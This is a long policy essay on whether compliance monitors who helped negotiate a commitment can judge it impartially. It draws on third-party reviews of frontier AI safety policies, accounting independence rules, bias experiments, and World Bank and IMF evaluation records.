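# Independence of Compliance Monitors Who Helped Negotiate the Commitments They Assess

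## Negotiating a commitment and judging whether it is kept

A compliance monitor is a person or body that assesses whether someone has kept a commitment, meaning a stated promise about future conduct that somebody else can check. The promise may be part of a contract or regulation, or it may be voluntary. Banking, nuclear power, oil and gas, and aviation all use outside monitors. Some are *participating monitors*, who advised on, mediated, drafted or bargained over the commitment and later judge whether the other side has kept it, although most people assume monitors have no such history. That earlier role could both bias the monitor's judgement and make it better informed.

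The issue matters for AI because developers of the most capable systems now publish frontier safety policies, which link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) count twelve companies with such a policy as of May 2025 and discuss who could check whether a company follows its own. They rate specialist evaluation firms high on knowledge of AI and the big accounting firms low. The paper's listed affiliations include one of those evaluators, the Berkeley nonprofit METR, which is a possible conflict of interest in the rating. If few organisations are qualified to review, a reviewer is more likely to have already advised a developer.

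A hypothetical developer makes a conditional deployment commitment, promising to release its next model only if (a) the model scores below 20% on a test of a dangerous capability and (b) its safeguards are "adequate". A monitor helped choose both conditions. Months later, the same monitor runs the test and measures 19%, plus or minus 3 points, and the developer wants to release the model.

### From terms to consequences

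A commitment like this passes through five steps, and different people can hold the role at each.

| Step | In the example | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting terms | Choosing the test, the 20% line and safeguards as a condition | The developer, a regulator or other counterparty, an adviser, a mediator |
| Drafting | Writing "below 20%" and "adequate" | Lawyers, policy staff, the author of a template |
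| Gathering evidence | Running the test, reading records, interviewing staff | The developer, an evaluation firm, public inspectors |
| Deciding on breach | Comparing the 19% and the safeguards with the two terms | The monitor, a panel, a court |
| Imposing consequences | Delaying the release, publishing the finding, fining the developer, or doing nothing | The developer's board, a regulator, a court |

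In the voluntary reviews that Homewood and colleagues consider, the company writes the policy, commissions the reviewer and decides what happens after a bad result. The possible responses they list range from delaying nothing to delaying certain actions until the company complies in every area. If the company delays nothing, a breach finding (the monitor's conclusion that the company did not keep the commitment) can affect it only through publicity, and the company may have chosen to publish nothing.

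The steps are less distinct in practice than they look in a table. A reviewer who meets a vague promise can apply it as written or first translate it into a list of controls and check each one. Homewood and colleagues rightly treat that translation as a method of assessment, but it is also drafting. A monitor who had no part in the negotiation but decides in month nine that "adequate" means eleven particular controls has written part of the commitment they will assess at the next review.

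Giving feedback creates a milder version of the same problem. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic, along with an updated version covering changes that METR expected the company to make. If a reviewer's own comments prompt such changes, the reviewer is partly judging its own advice in the updated review.

### Five ways of having taken part

"Participation" covers several quite different histories. They leave the monitor with different things to defend.

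*Advising on design* means recommending a test or a threshold while the developer decides. But the adviser can in effect make the decision if nobody at the developer understands the test well enough to question a suggested threshold of, say, 20%.

*Mediating* means helping two sides agree on a text. A mediator need not care whether the threshold is 15% or 25%, but probably wants the agreement to survive, and a finding of breach may end it.

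A monitor that bargained as a party to the commitment has its own interests in the outcome. A public authority that gave something up in return for the promise wants the promise kept, but it may also want to be seen to have struck a good bargain. These two wishes can pull its later findings in opposite directions.

*Writing the template* that others adopt does not involve dealing with the particular developer. METR played roughly this role for the earliest company safety policies. The writer's reputation depends on the template, so a failure at one company reflects on every company that copied it.

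*Negotiating access terms* affects what the monitor can see and publish, but not the content of the commitment. Recent reviews of Anthropic show how much these terms vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers write that they changed only minor wording and some points of method, not their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on much wider access. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

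*Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a UA.News article relaying TechCrunch's reporting, describes a newer arrangement with three tiers of reviewers. Reviewers in the lowest tier, whose scope is narrow, need Anthropic's permission to publish, while those in the middle tier do not. METR is the only reviewer in the top tier and has nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports, though it may ask for removals in a few defined categories.

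A monitor that accepted narrow access during negotiations has its own stake in the assessment, because reporting that it saw too little to judge would also show that it agreed to poor terms.

### Independence and the threats to it

Accountants have the most developed vocabulary for these issues. The *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025), the current edition of the code issued by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), covers checks on compliance with law or regulation as well as audits of accounts.

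Independence there has two parts. Independence of mind, or independence in fact, means reaching a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the assessor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. A monitor can have the first without the second. Our invented monitor may judge the 19% with a clear head, but a journalist who learns who chose the threshold may still reasonably doubt that judgement.

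Impartiality is a narrower concept, meaning the monitor's disposition to reach whichever conclusion the evidence supports. IESBA uses a similar term, "objectivity", for exercising judgement without being compromised by bias, conflict of interest or undue influence. Independence concerns the monitor's ties and roles, and rules can effectively govern only the ties, not the monitor's disposition.

The self-review threat is the risk that an assessor "will not appropriately evaluate the results of a previous judgment made" when relying on that judgement to form a new one. IESBA's definition also covers earlier judgements by anyone else in the same firm, so reassigning the assessment to a colleague does not take the case outside the definition.

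Participating monitors fit this definition a little awkwardly. In IESBA's standard examples, an accountant has worked on the thing being assessed, such as by installing a financial system and then reporting on how well it works, or by preparing figures and then vouching for them. A monitor who helped write a commitment has worked on the *criteria*, IESBA's word for the benchmarks an assessor uses. A monitor who designed the developer's safeguards and then called them adequate would fit IESBA's examples directly. Choosing the 20% line is a less direct case, because strictly the monitor only has to check whether the model scored below it, not whether 20% was a wise choice. But the monitor still relies on its earlier judgement that the test measures the danger, and the person who picked the test is best placed to notice if it turns out to be a poor one.

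IESBA also allows a firm to advise a client, provided the client's management makes the decisions that are management's responsibility. A firm that sets policy for a client has taken on a management responsibility, which IESBA forbids when it relates to what the firm will assess. For some audit clients, IESBA prohibits advisory services entirely.

Other threats often turn up alongside self-review, and critics of a monitor tend to run them together.

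A self-interest threat arises if the monitor hopes to sell the developer more work, whether or not the monitor ever saw a draft of the commitment. Homewood and colleagues emphasise that auditors want to keep large clients, and that a reviewer has a conflict if it also sells the company consulting or model evaluations. METR is less exposed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes it as a nonprofit that runs on donations and accepts no compensation for its work, although companies give it access and tokens (in effect, free use of their models). Some self-interest threat remains because METR could not do its job without access. Returning the tokens would not reduce the self-review threat, because the monitor would still have chosen the 20% line.

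Advocacy is the threat that someone promotes a client's position so far that they lose objectivity, as our monitor might after touring legislatures to praise the commitment as a model for the industry. Familiarity comes from a long or close relationship, so an embedded evaluator with a company laptop and desk can face this threat without having helped draft the commitment. IESBA's remaining category, intimidation, covers pressure from the client, and a developer's veto over publication comes close to it. One circumstance can create several of these threats. A year of negotiation creates familiarity and also gives the monitor a text to defend, so it is hard to attribute any particular lenient finding to self-review rather than familiarity.

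### A score of 19% and the word "adequate"

Checking term (a) looks like a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the 3 points are the margin of error at 95% confidence. A test of 660 questions would give roughly that margin, since 1.96 × √(0.19 × 0.81 / 660) is about 0.03. The confidence interval then runs from 16% to 22%, and a monitor who began with no view about the model's true rate should think there is about a one in four chance that it is 20% or higher.

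The developer has met the term if "scores below 20%" refers to the measured score, or if it means that the true rate is more likely than not below 20%. If it means that the monitor should be 95% confident of a true rate below 20%, the developer has not met the term, because the measured score would have had to be about 17.5% or lower. The wording does not specify which reading applies, though the first is the most literal. The monitor who was at the drafting may remember, or believe it remembers, what everyone intended.

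Judgment also affects how the score is produced. On 660 questions, 19% is about 125 correct answers and the 20% threshold is 132, so about seven answers separate release from delay. Somebody decides whether to throw out a flawed question, how to grade a partly correct answer, how many attempts the model gets and which tools it may use. A monitor can make each of these choices in good faith and still favor the same outcome every time.

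Even so, the tester's discretion is limited. If the model had scored 8% or 35%, the three readings would have agreed on whether the commitment was kept. A second tester using the same questions and grading rules could also repeat the test and reveal any bias.

Anthropic and METR came close to this situation in 2026. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" was the more informative description. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but still thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

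METR also estimated how fast Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing compared with the rate before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval is wide enough that honest people could disagree about whether the true figure is above 2. It is mildly reassuring that a monitor with negotiated access reached a less favourable conclusion than the company had, but nobody knows what a monitor with no such ties would have concluded from the same files.

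Term (b) sets no limits of that kind. Suppose the safeguards stop 97 of 100 known attacks. That might be adequate against a bored teenager but hopeless against a state laboratory, and the term does not specify which attacker it means. No score can settle whether the developer complied, and a second assessor's disagreement would show only that two people read a word differently. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of commitments this vague can become box-ticking, because the words cover such a wide range of conduct. They also distinguish compliance reviews, which assess whether a company follows its policy, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the policy and its implementation are good enough for the risk. Under term (b), the monitor cannot do the first without the second, because deciding whether the developer complied requires deciding whether the safeguards are good enough.

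Homewood and colleagues mention another possible outcome: the reviewer reports that it cannot determine compliance. When the term being assessed is "adequate", this may often be the right answer. It is awkward for a monitor that helped negotiate the commitment, because it implies that a term the monitor helped choose was too vague to apply. Self-review may suppress this finding more than it biases the choice between breach and no breach.

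### The question, stated exactly

IESBA's test for an accountant's own conclusions is whether another party, reasonable and informed and weighing the same facts, would probably reach them too. The same idea gives a precise form to the dispute about participating monitors. Hold the commitment and the evidence E fixed, and vary only whether the monitor took part:

$$\Delta(E) = P(\text{breach finding} \mid E, \text{took part}) - P(\text{breach finding} \mid E, \text{did not take part})$$

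A negative Δ means that participation makes the monitor more lenient, and a positive Δ means that it makes the monitor more severe. Most people expect leniency, and self-interest and familiarity do usually push that way, but self-review can push either way. A monitor proud of the 20% line might pass the model, because a kept promise shows that the commitment works, or fail it, because a breach finding shows that the line is a real constraint. A monitor who argued for 10% and lost may want a reason to fail the model. Δ can also be negative in some cases and positive in others and average out to zero, even though the findings that developers and the public receive still depend on who took part in the negotiations.

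The formula deliberately omits one large effect. Taking part in the negotiation can change E, because someone who helped write the safeguards clause may know which records to ask for. That could improve the finding even if Δ were large and negative. A gap between the two monitors also doesn't show which of them is wrong. Suppose the parties agreed during the negotiation that "adequate" meant adequate against a state laboratory, but never wrote it down. A monitor who took part and fails the developer on that ground is then applying the actual agreement, and an outside monitor who passes the developer has misread the text.

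## How earlier involvement affects judgement

A participating monitor can judge the same evidence differently from an outsider for at least five reasons, several of which can apply at once. The monitor has an earlier decision to stand by, notices and remembers some evidence more readily than the rest, has heard figures during the negotiation, remembers what the drafters meant, and may lose credibility by admitting a mistake. Most of the relevant experiments involve people rating employees, valuing companies or awarding damages rather than checking commitments, so they are better evidence that these effects exist than of their size in monitors.

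### Standing by an earlier decision

Suppose a manager promotes someone who then does badly. The manager can conclude that the promotion was a mistake or treat the bad results as a slow start. Psychologists use the term *escalation of commitment* for the tendency to judge later evidence in a way that justifies an earlier choice. A manager with this tendency gives less weight to bad news and rates the employee more kindly than a stranger would on the same record.

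Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982) tested the effect of earlier involvement on 298 business students. The experimental group played a vice president of a retail company and chose one of three internal candidates to manage a store. The control group learned that a predecessor had made the choice. Everyone then saw two years of disappointing figures, recommended a pay rise for the manager, rated the manager's potential for further promotion and forecast the store's results. The students who had chosen the manager themselves were consistently more generous.

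In *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, Angelovski, Brandts and Sola (2016) point out that nobody in that design gained or lost anything by rating inaccurately, and that the comparison cannot show whether the students who chose were too kind or the others were too strict.

Their own experiment, with undergraduates in Barcelona, added an outside standard. Each student manager read six candidates' answers to a ten-question personality questionnaire and hired one of them. A random draw, presented as a decision by "top management", then assigned the manager one of the rejected candidates. The manager also had a third employee from the start. All three employees answered two open questions about a short business case, and the manager graded each employee's answers from 0 to 100. Three experts provided the outside standard by grading the same answers without knowing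 who had written them or how that person had got the job.

The questionnaire used for hiring turned out not to predict performance on the case, so managers had no good reason to expect better answers from the person they had picked.

In the baseline version, 30 managers received a fixed €12 whatever grades they gave. On average, they graded their own hires 16 points higher than the experts did, and their other two employees 5 or 6 points higher. Because some people grade everyone generously, the researchers tested each employee's share of the manager's three grades instead of the raw numbers. The hired employee's share was 35.7% from managers and 32.0% from experts (p = 0.017). The manager's grades determined how the three employees split €36, so the difference was worth about €1.30 to the person hired.

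If a new attack gets past safeguards that a monitor recommended to the developer, the monitor can treat the attack as an oddity or as evidence that the safeguards were never adequate. Someone who had recommended different safeguards would probably find the second explanation easier to accept.

### When a participating monitor becomes harsher

Every manager in Barcelona had also rejected someone they then had to work with. The monitor that argued for a 10% threshold and lost is in much the same position, and standing by its earlier view would make it assess compliance more severely.

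F. David Schoorman looked for this effect in a 1988 field experiment, which Angelovski and colleagues describe. Supervisors in a large public-sector organisation rated their employees. Some had played no part in hiring the person they rated, some had taken part and agreed with the decision, and some had taken part and disagreed. Compared with supervisors who had not been involved, those who had agreed gave higher ratings and those who had disagreed gave lower ones, although the second difference was smaller.

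Because these were real employees, the result is more lifelike than most but harder to interpret. Schoorman did not randomly assign supervisors to agree or disagree with a hire, and had no outside measure of the employees' job performance. A supervisor who opposed a hire may have noticed a real weakness at the interview, in which case the low rating could be accurate.

Slaughter and Greguras (2008), in *Bias in Performance Ratings*, removed that difficulty by studying the choice in a laboratory. In one session, 210 participants chose between two candidates for a sales job. In another, they rated the person they had chosen, the person they had rejected, or a third person whose application they had never seen. They overrated the chosen candidate but did not underrate the rejected one.

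Angelovski and colleagues found the same pattern in their baseline. Managers gave rejected employees a slightly smaller share of the grades than experts did, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.17). The pattern changed in two further versions, again with 30 managers each. In one, the managers first answered the business case themselves. In the other, the researchers paid managers for accuracy, deducting €1 for each point of average difference between their grades and the experts'.

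The table gives the average number of points by which managers' grades exceeded the experts', calculated from the paper's mean grades.

| Version | Assigned from the start | Hired by the manager | Rejected by the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | +5 | +16 | +6 |
| Manager does the task first | +12 | +6 | +3 |
| Pay for accuracy | +11 | +7 | +2 |

Managers no longer favoured their own hires once they had done the task or had money at stake, and the rejected employees now did worst. When managers were paid for accuracy, they gave rejected employees 28.5% of the grades, compared with 32.4% from experts (p = 0.010), a difference worth about €1.40 to each rejected employee. When managers had done the task first, the effect was in the same direction but weaker (p = 0.07).

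The researchers call this a negative bias, but in raw points managers still graded the rejected employees slightly higher than the experts did. They were generous to everyone, but least generous to the employees they had rejected. A monitor could show the same bias without inventing faults, by giving one developer the benefit of the doubt less often than another.

The statistical evidence is fairly weak. The three versions included six tests of managers' bias in total, and even the smallest p-value, 0.010, narrowly misses the usual 5% standard after the simplest correction for multiple tests. The tendency to favour one's own choice is better established, since it also appears in the three other studies. Harshness towards a rejected choice appears in Schoorman's data and under some conditions in Barcelona, but not in Slaughter and Greguras's experiment.

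If monitors who got their way do become lenient and those who lost become severe, knowing that a monitor took part in the negotiations reveals little about the likely direction of Δ, the gap between participating and outside monitors. It would be more useful to know which terms the monitor argued for and whether it got them.

### What the monitor notices and remembers

A compliance file can run to thousands of pages, and nobody reads all of it with equal care. A monitor's expectations, perhaps that the safeguards work or that the developer cuts corners, affect which records the monitor opens, which anomalies they check again and which facts they remember when writing the report. The report's conclusion can then follow logically from a one-sided set of facts.

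This could happen with the test in the invented example. Suppose that 40 of the model's 660 answers are partly correct and the grader has to decide which to count. An outsider counts 20 of them, which brings the total to 132 correct answers, or exactly 20%, so the model fails the condition of scoring below 20%. A monitor who expects the model to pass looks harder for flaws in each doubtful answer and counts only 13. That brings the total to 125, or about 19%, and the developer may release the model. The monitor may be able to defend each of the seven extra rejections on its own.

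Kramer and Maas (2020), in *Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluation Judgments*, propose that selective attention is one cause of the bias in performance ratings. Their participants acted as managers who had recommended for or against an employee's promotion, and then evaluated that employee from a report on several performance measures. This role is closer to a monitor's than the roles in most hiring experiments, because the manager had only advised on the decision and could later attend to some measures in the report more than others.

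Arguing for one side can have a similar effect. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) suggest in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* that the arguments people make in a partisan role come to mind more easily when they later try to be neutral. If so, asking them to be impartial, or even paying them to be, should not be enough.

Moore and colleagues tested this with 112 people in groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of an invented company, and an agent for each. Everyone received the same information about the company. The agents first advised their clients on its value. Each agent then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of an expert panel's.

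The experts put the company's value at $14 million. The sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

The agents realised that their roles had affected their judgement, but they underestimated the effect. Sellers' agents thought the role had raised their figure by $0.89 million, while buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together these estimates account for about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million. A monitor who admits to being slightly attached to an agreement, and sincerely tries to correct for it, may likewise correct far too little.

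Some agents earned a flat fee, some earned more when their client got a good price, and some hoped that the client would give them future business. The size of the bias in their private valuations did not differ reliably between these arrangements. In a follow-up with another 112 people, all agents earned a flat fee, and sellers' agents still gave higher private valuations ($16.5 million) than buyers' agents ($11.3 million). Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased than the others, but that difference could have been chance (p = 0.11).

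The agents in these experiments had taken a side, but they had not written terms they later had to apply. The experiments are therefore most relevant to a monitor that bargained as a party or promoted the commitment in public. They are less relevant to a monitor that gave both sides technical advice, because it has fewer arguments for one side to remember.

### Figures heard in the negotiation

People who have to estimate an uncertain number tend to start from whatever number is available and adjust too little. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, and it happens even when the starting number isn't sensible. In one experiment, people gave higher estimates of San Francisco's average temperature after being asked whether it was above 558 degrees Fahrenheit. In a negotiation, the anchor is an offer or a demand, and later estimates end up closer to it than they would otherwise have been.

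In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) tested this with working judges at American judicial education conferences. Of the 265 judges they recruited, 175 answered a question about settlement talks. The judges read about a 31-year-old teacher who had lost an arm after a company's truck hit him. The company admitted fault, so the judges only had to set the damages for pain and suffering.

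In the story, the judge had earlier presided over a failed attempt to settle the case. Some judges read that the teacher's lawyer had demanded a particular sum in those talks, while others read about the talks but were given no figure. All of them also read a reminder that settlement discussions are not admissible at trial.

| Demand heard in the settlement talks | Judges | Mean award | Median award |
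|---|---|---|---|
| No figure (comparison for the low demand) | 47 | $1,396,000 | $600,000 |
| $175,000 | 53 | $612,000 | $500,000 |
| No figure (comparison for the high demand) | 37 | $808,000 | $700,000 |
| $10 million | 38 | $2,210,000 | $1,000,000 |

The low demand cut the mean award by more than half, and the high demand nearly tripled it. The medians moved much less, down 17% and up 43%, and probably better reflect the effect on a typical judge. The means are also noisy. They differed by nearly $600,000 between the two groups that heard no figure, even though both read almost the same story. But the lower and upper quartiles moved in the same direction as the medians, so a few eccentric judges did not produce the whole effect. With the $10 million demand, for example, the upper quartile rose from $1 million to $3 million.

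It is less clear that the judges were irrational. As the authors acknowledge, a demand is some evidence of how badly the plaintiff believes he has been hurt, but the judges failed to obey the rule against using that information. In a real trial they would hear far more about the case, which might weaken the effect. The authors nevertheless advise a judge who has tried to settle a case not to preside if it goes to trial.

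The judges in this story had not proposed a figure or argued for either side, but hearing the figures was enough to affect their judgement. They were in the position of a mediator, who might seem to be the safest kind of participating monitor.

Anchoring should affect judgements about the 20% threshold less than judgements about what counts as "adequate", because the threshold is a written number. Suppose the developer said during the talks that the best available safeguards stop 90% of known attacks. Safeguards that stop 97% then look excellent. If the monitor instead remembers an expert who insisted on 99.9%, the same safeguards look poor. A monitor who heard both figures may not know which one is influencing its judgement.

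### Reading the text as the drafters meant it

A monitor who helped write the word "adequate" into a commitment remembers the attacker everyone was worried about, the example that settled an argument, and perhaps the stronger wording that the developer's lawyer refused. These memories change the standard that the monitor applies. The monitor may then judge the developer against a recollection of the negotiations, which nobody else can consult, rather than against the written commitment.

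A drafter who remembers an unwritten agreement about state laboratories will be stricter than an outsider, but one who remembers the developer talking about ordinary users may be more lenient. Either drafter may not notice that the word is ambiguous, and so may never consider reporting that compliance cannot be determined.

People are often bad at ignoring what they know, so telling a monitor to apply only the written words may not be enough. Wistrich and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers in which college students read about a murder case with weak evidence. When there was no recording of the defendant incriminating himself, 24% of students found him guilty, compared with 79% when there was an admissible recording. The figure was 55% when the judge told students to disregard the recording because the police had made it illegally, but 24% when the judge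 told them to disregard it because it was almost inaudible.

The students could apparently disregard evidence they had stopped believing, but they found it harder to disregard evidence they believed but were not allowed to use. A drafter's memory of the negotiation is usually more like the illegal recording, because the drafter thinks it is true and relevant and only a rule forbids using it.

In other mock-jury experiments, an instruction to ignore evidence sometimes works, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes backfires. In an early study of damages awards, juries that learned the defendant was insured awarded $37,000 on average, while juries that learned this and were then told to ignore it awarded $46,000. In other studies, people overcorrect and favour the side that the evidence they were told to ignore would have hurt. A monitor trying hard not to read its own intentions into a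 clause might likewise read it too narrowly.

These experiments support the general idea that knowledge is hard to set aside. However, no participants interpreted a clause they had written themselves, so the results give no estimate of how much a drafter's reading of "adequate" would differ from anyone else's.

### Protecting a reputation

A monitor can also see the evidence clearly and still defend its old judgement. In this case, public opinion affects which finding the monitor is willing to report, but not what it privately believes.

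Suppose half of all monitors are able and half are mediocre. Able monitors choose a good test 90% of the time, and mediocre ones 60% of the time. Our monitor discovers privately that the test it chose does not measure the danger. If it says so, observers should lower their estimate that it is able from 50% to 20%, since only 10% of able monitors choose a bad test, compared with 40% of mediocre ones:

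$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{bad test}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.2$$

If observers expect monitors to be candid, they will take silence to mean that the test was good, and the same calculation raises their estimate to 60%. Suppose also that a monitor caught hiding a bad test loses all credibility, and that this happens with probability *q*. A monitor that cares only about its reputation then stays silent whenever

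$$0.6 \times (1-q) > 0.2$$

which means whenever the chance of being caught is below two in three. If observers are cynical and assume that every monitor hides its mistakes, silence tells them nothing and their estimate stays at 50%. The monitor still hides the mistake unless the chance of being caught is above 60%.

These numbers are invented, but the argument holds even if the monitor reasons correctly. It would help to give other people enough evidence to catch the monitor, but not to give the monitor better evidence, because it already knows that the test is bad.

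*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996), by the economists Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, develops this idea more fully. In their model, a manager makes a series of investment decisions and wants to look like a fast learner. Early on, the manager exaggerates the importance of their information. Later, they become too reluctant to change course, because a big change would imply that their earlier views were wrong. To an observer, this looks like the psychologists' escalation of commitment, but the manager in the model is not deceived about anything.

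Under the model, experience could change the direction of a monitor's bias. A new monitor might overreact to its first piece of alarming evidence in order to look perceptive, while one with years of published findings might dismiss similar evidence because accepting it would mean contradicting more of its earlier work. A monitor that the public already suspects of being too close to the developer may also lean towards severity, because it wants to prove its independence by finding a breach.

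Concern for reputation cannot explain all of the laboratory results. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments wrote private valuations that their clients never saw, and had a financial reason to be accurate, yet those valuations were still biased. The agents seem to have believed their own figures. Actual monitors put their names to their findings, so both sincere error and concern for reputation could bias them, and readers could not usually tell from a published report which had done so.

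### From hiring files to compliance files

Another experiment by Moore and colleagues is the closest match to a compliance review in this literature. The participants were 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether the company's proposed treatment complied with them. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined that an outside investor had.

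Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor (p = 0.037). The difference is a little over a third of a standard deviation, or about two extra approvals for every five auditors who read all five cases. The effect is modest, but a written instruction was enough to produce it, even though the auditors had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". They had also recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice, so they had unusual reason to be careful.

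The experiment does not test self-review, because the auditors had no earlier judgement of their own to defend. But it resembles a compliance review in that they applied a written standard to facts and gave a yes-or-no answer. The cases were deliberately borderline, and the effect would presumably be smaller where the rules were clear. This fits the earlier contrast between the word "adequate" and a test score of 8% or 35%.

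A more basic difference is that a manager who hires someone later assesses a person they chose, whereas a monitor that helped set the 20% threshold chose only the criteria. The hiring results therefore apply most directly to a monitor that recommended the safeguards it is now reviewing, and only by analogy to one that helped write the clause about them.

When the outcome is pass or fail, a bias in the developer's favour changes it only if the safeguards fall just short of the pass mark. In the Barcelona baseline, managers favoured their own hires by roughly 10 points more than their other employees. If a monitor graded safeguards out of 100 with a pass mark of 60, a bias of that size would change the result only for safeguards that deserved between 50 and 60.

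Real reviews may show more or less bias than these laboratory experiments. Participants made their earlier choice in minutes and had little reason to care about it, whereas a negotiator may have spent months defending a clause to colleagues. However, monitors often have to give reasons, and someone else may read a draft, which could reduce bias.

That second reader may be a weaker safeguard than one would hope. In Barcelona, the employees also graded each other. Those who had been with the manager from the start had no part in the hiring decision but knew whom the manager had chosen. They gave the hired employee 61.5% of the combined grade for the hired and rejected employees, compared with 50.7% from the experts (p = 0.0015). The favour persisted when managers had done the task first, and disappeared when managers were paid for accuracy. The researchers suggest conformity as an explanation.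 A colleague who reviews a monitor's draft may similarly adopt the monitor's view of the agreement without having attended any negotiating sessions.

In the Barcelona experiment, the managers' earlier choice gave them no useful information about the work they later graded, so the experiment could measure bias on its own. Negotiators usually learn something about the developer, the test and the purpose of each clause. When a monitor who helped negotiate the commitments disagrees with an outsider, that knowledge may explain part of the disagreement, and the experiment cannot show how much comes from bias.

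## The record of bodies that assessed their own agreements or advice

Public lenders, rating agencies, auditors and prosecutors have all judged agreements or products that they helped to shape, some of them for decades. Their records are harder to interpret than the Barcelona experiment because very few institutions measure Δ directly, by giving the same file to two people, only one of whom took part in the negotiations. Researchers instead compare the participant's judgement with other evidence, such as a second office's rating, a later downgrade or a court ruling, and these comparisons can mislead in different ways. Credit ratings and company audits are harder still to interpret, because the client also pays the rating agency or auditor.

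### World Bank projects

When a World Bank project ends, Bank staff rate its results in a completion report. The Bank itself agreed the project with the borrowing government and supervised it. The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), which is part of the Bank but does not run its projects, reviews every report and issues its own ratings on the same criteria. It completed 307 reviews in the 2025 financial year.

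IEG's ratings tend to be lower than the staff's, and people at the Bank call the difference the "disconnect". IEG reviews every project, so staff cannot keep an awkward one from it. Both use the same criteria, so their ratings should differ mainly because they apply those criteria differently. Few institutions routinely measure anything so close to Δ.

The average gap between staff and IEG ratings can understate how often they disagree. If staff rate 85 of 100 projects as satisfactory, and IEG downgrades 11 of those and upgrades one of the other 15, the gap is 10 percentage points, but the ratings of 12 projects depend on who judges them.

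The gap between the staff's ratings and IEG's may also understate how much staff overrate their projects. IEG doesn't visit the projects for these reviews. It relies on the evidence in the staff's own report and an interview with the project's last team leader, so if both omit a failure, IEG may never learn of it. Its reviewers also see the staff's rating before they settle on their own, which could pull their rating toward it. On the other hand, a reviewer may mark a project down because the report documents it badly. A team leader who saw clinics open may be right that the project worked, even if nobody kept the attendance figures.

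It is less clear whether staff rate projects generously because they negotiated them. Projects run for years, and the last team leader may have inherited an agreement that somebody else negotiated. That leader could still rate the project generously because their own supervision is under review too, or because they must keep working with the colleagues who designed it. Comparing leaders who negotiated their projects with leaders who inherited them would help separate these explanations, but the overall disconnect combines the two groups.

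### IMF programmes

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in difficulty if they accept conditions, such as a ceiling on the budget deficit. A team of IMF staff negotiates the programme and forecasts how the economy will perform under it. The staff later report to the Executive Board on whether the government has met the conditions. If the government has missed one, the Board can grant a waiver and keep lending.

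Most of the evidence concerns forecasts. *Growth and Adjustment Outcomes of IMF-Supported Programs*, from the IMF's internal watchdog, the Independent Evaluation Office, compares projections with outcomes in 114 programmes and finds that the initial growth projections were too optimistic. The office's full evaluation, which covers lending from 2008 to 2019, concludes that growth consistently fell short of projections but was higher than it would have been without the Fund. The forecasts could therefore be too optimistic even where the programmes helped.

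Staff forecast growth before they assess compliance, but a bad forecast can create the breach that they must later assess. Suppose a government promises a deficit of 3% of national income, and staff forecast an economy of 100, with revenue of 30 and spending of 33. If growth is 1% instead of the 3% they expected, the economy and revenue are both about 2% smaller than forecast. With spending still at 33, the deficit is about 3.7% of national income. The government has missed the target without spending more than it planned, and staff who recommend a waiver for that reason have to admit that their forecast was wrong.

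The shortfall in growth does not by itself show that negotiators forecast worse than outsiders. Governments usually turn to the IMF in a crisis, when nearly everyone forecasts badly. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Forecasts* (2014), the Fund's short-term forecasts were about as accurate as private ones, and both greatly overpredicted growth during recessions and national crises. Short-term forecasts for IMF programmes were unbiased in most cases but tended to be optimistic in high-profile ones.

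This finding is more favourable than the later evaluation's, perhaps partly because the later one covers different years and looks beyond the short term. The exception for high-profile cases is interesting because staff would least like to see those programmes fail. Governments on the Fund's board also take the closest interest in them, so staff may have been responding to pressure from those governments rather than defending their own agreement.

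The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Growth and Adjustment in IMF-Supported Programs* (2021) attributes a significant part of the optimism to modelling errors, particularly in assumptions about fiscal multipliers, which estimate how much growth changes when a government cuts spending or raises taxes. A forecaster who sets the multiplier too low will underestimate how much austerity reduces growth, whether or not they helped negotiate it.

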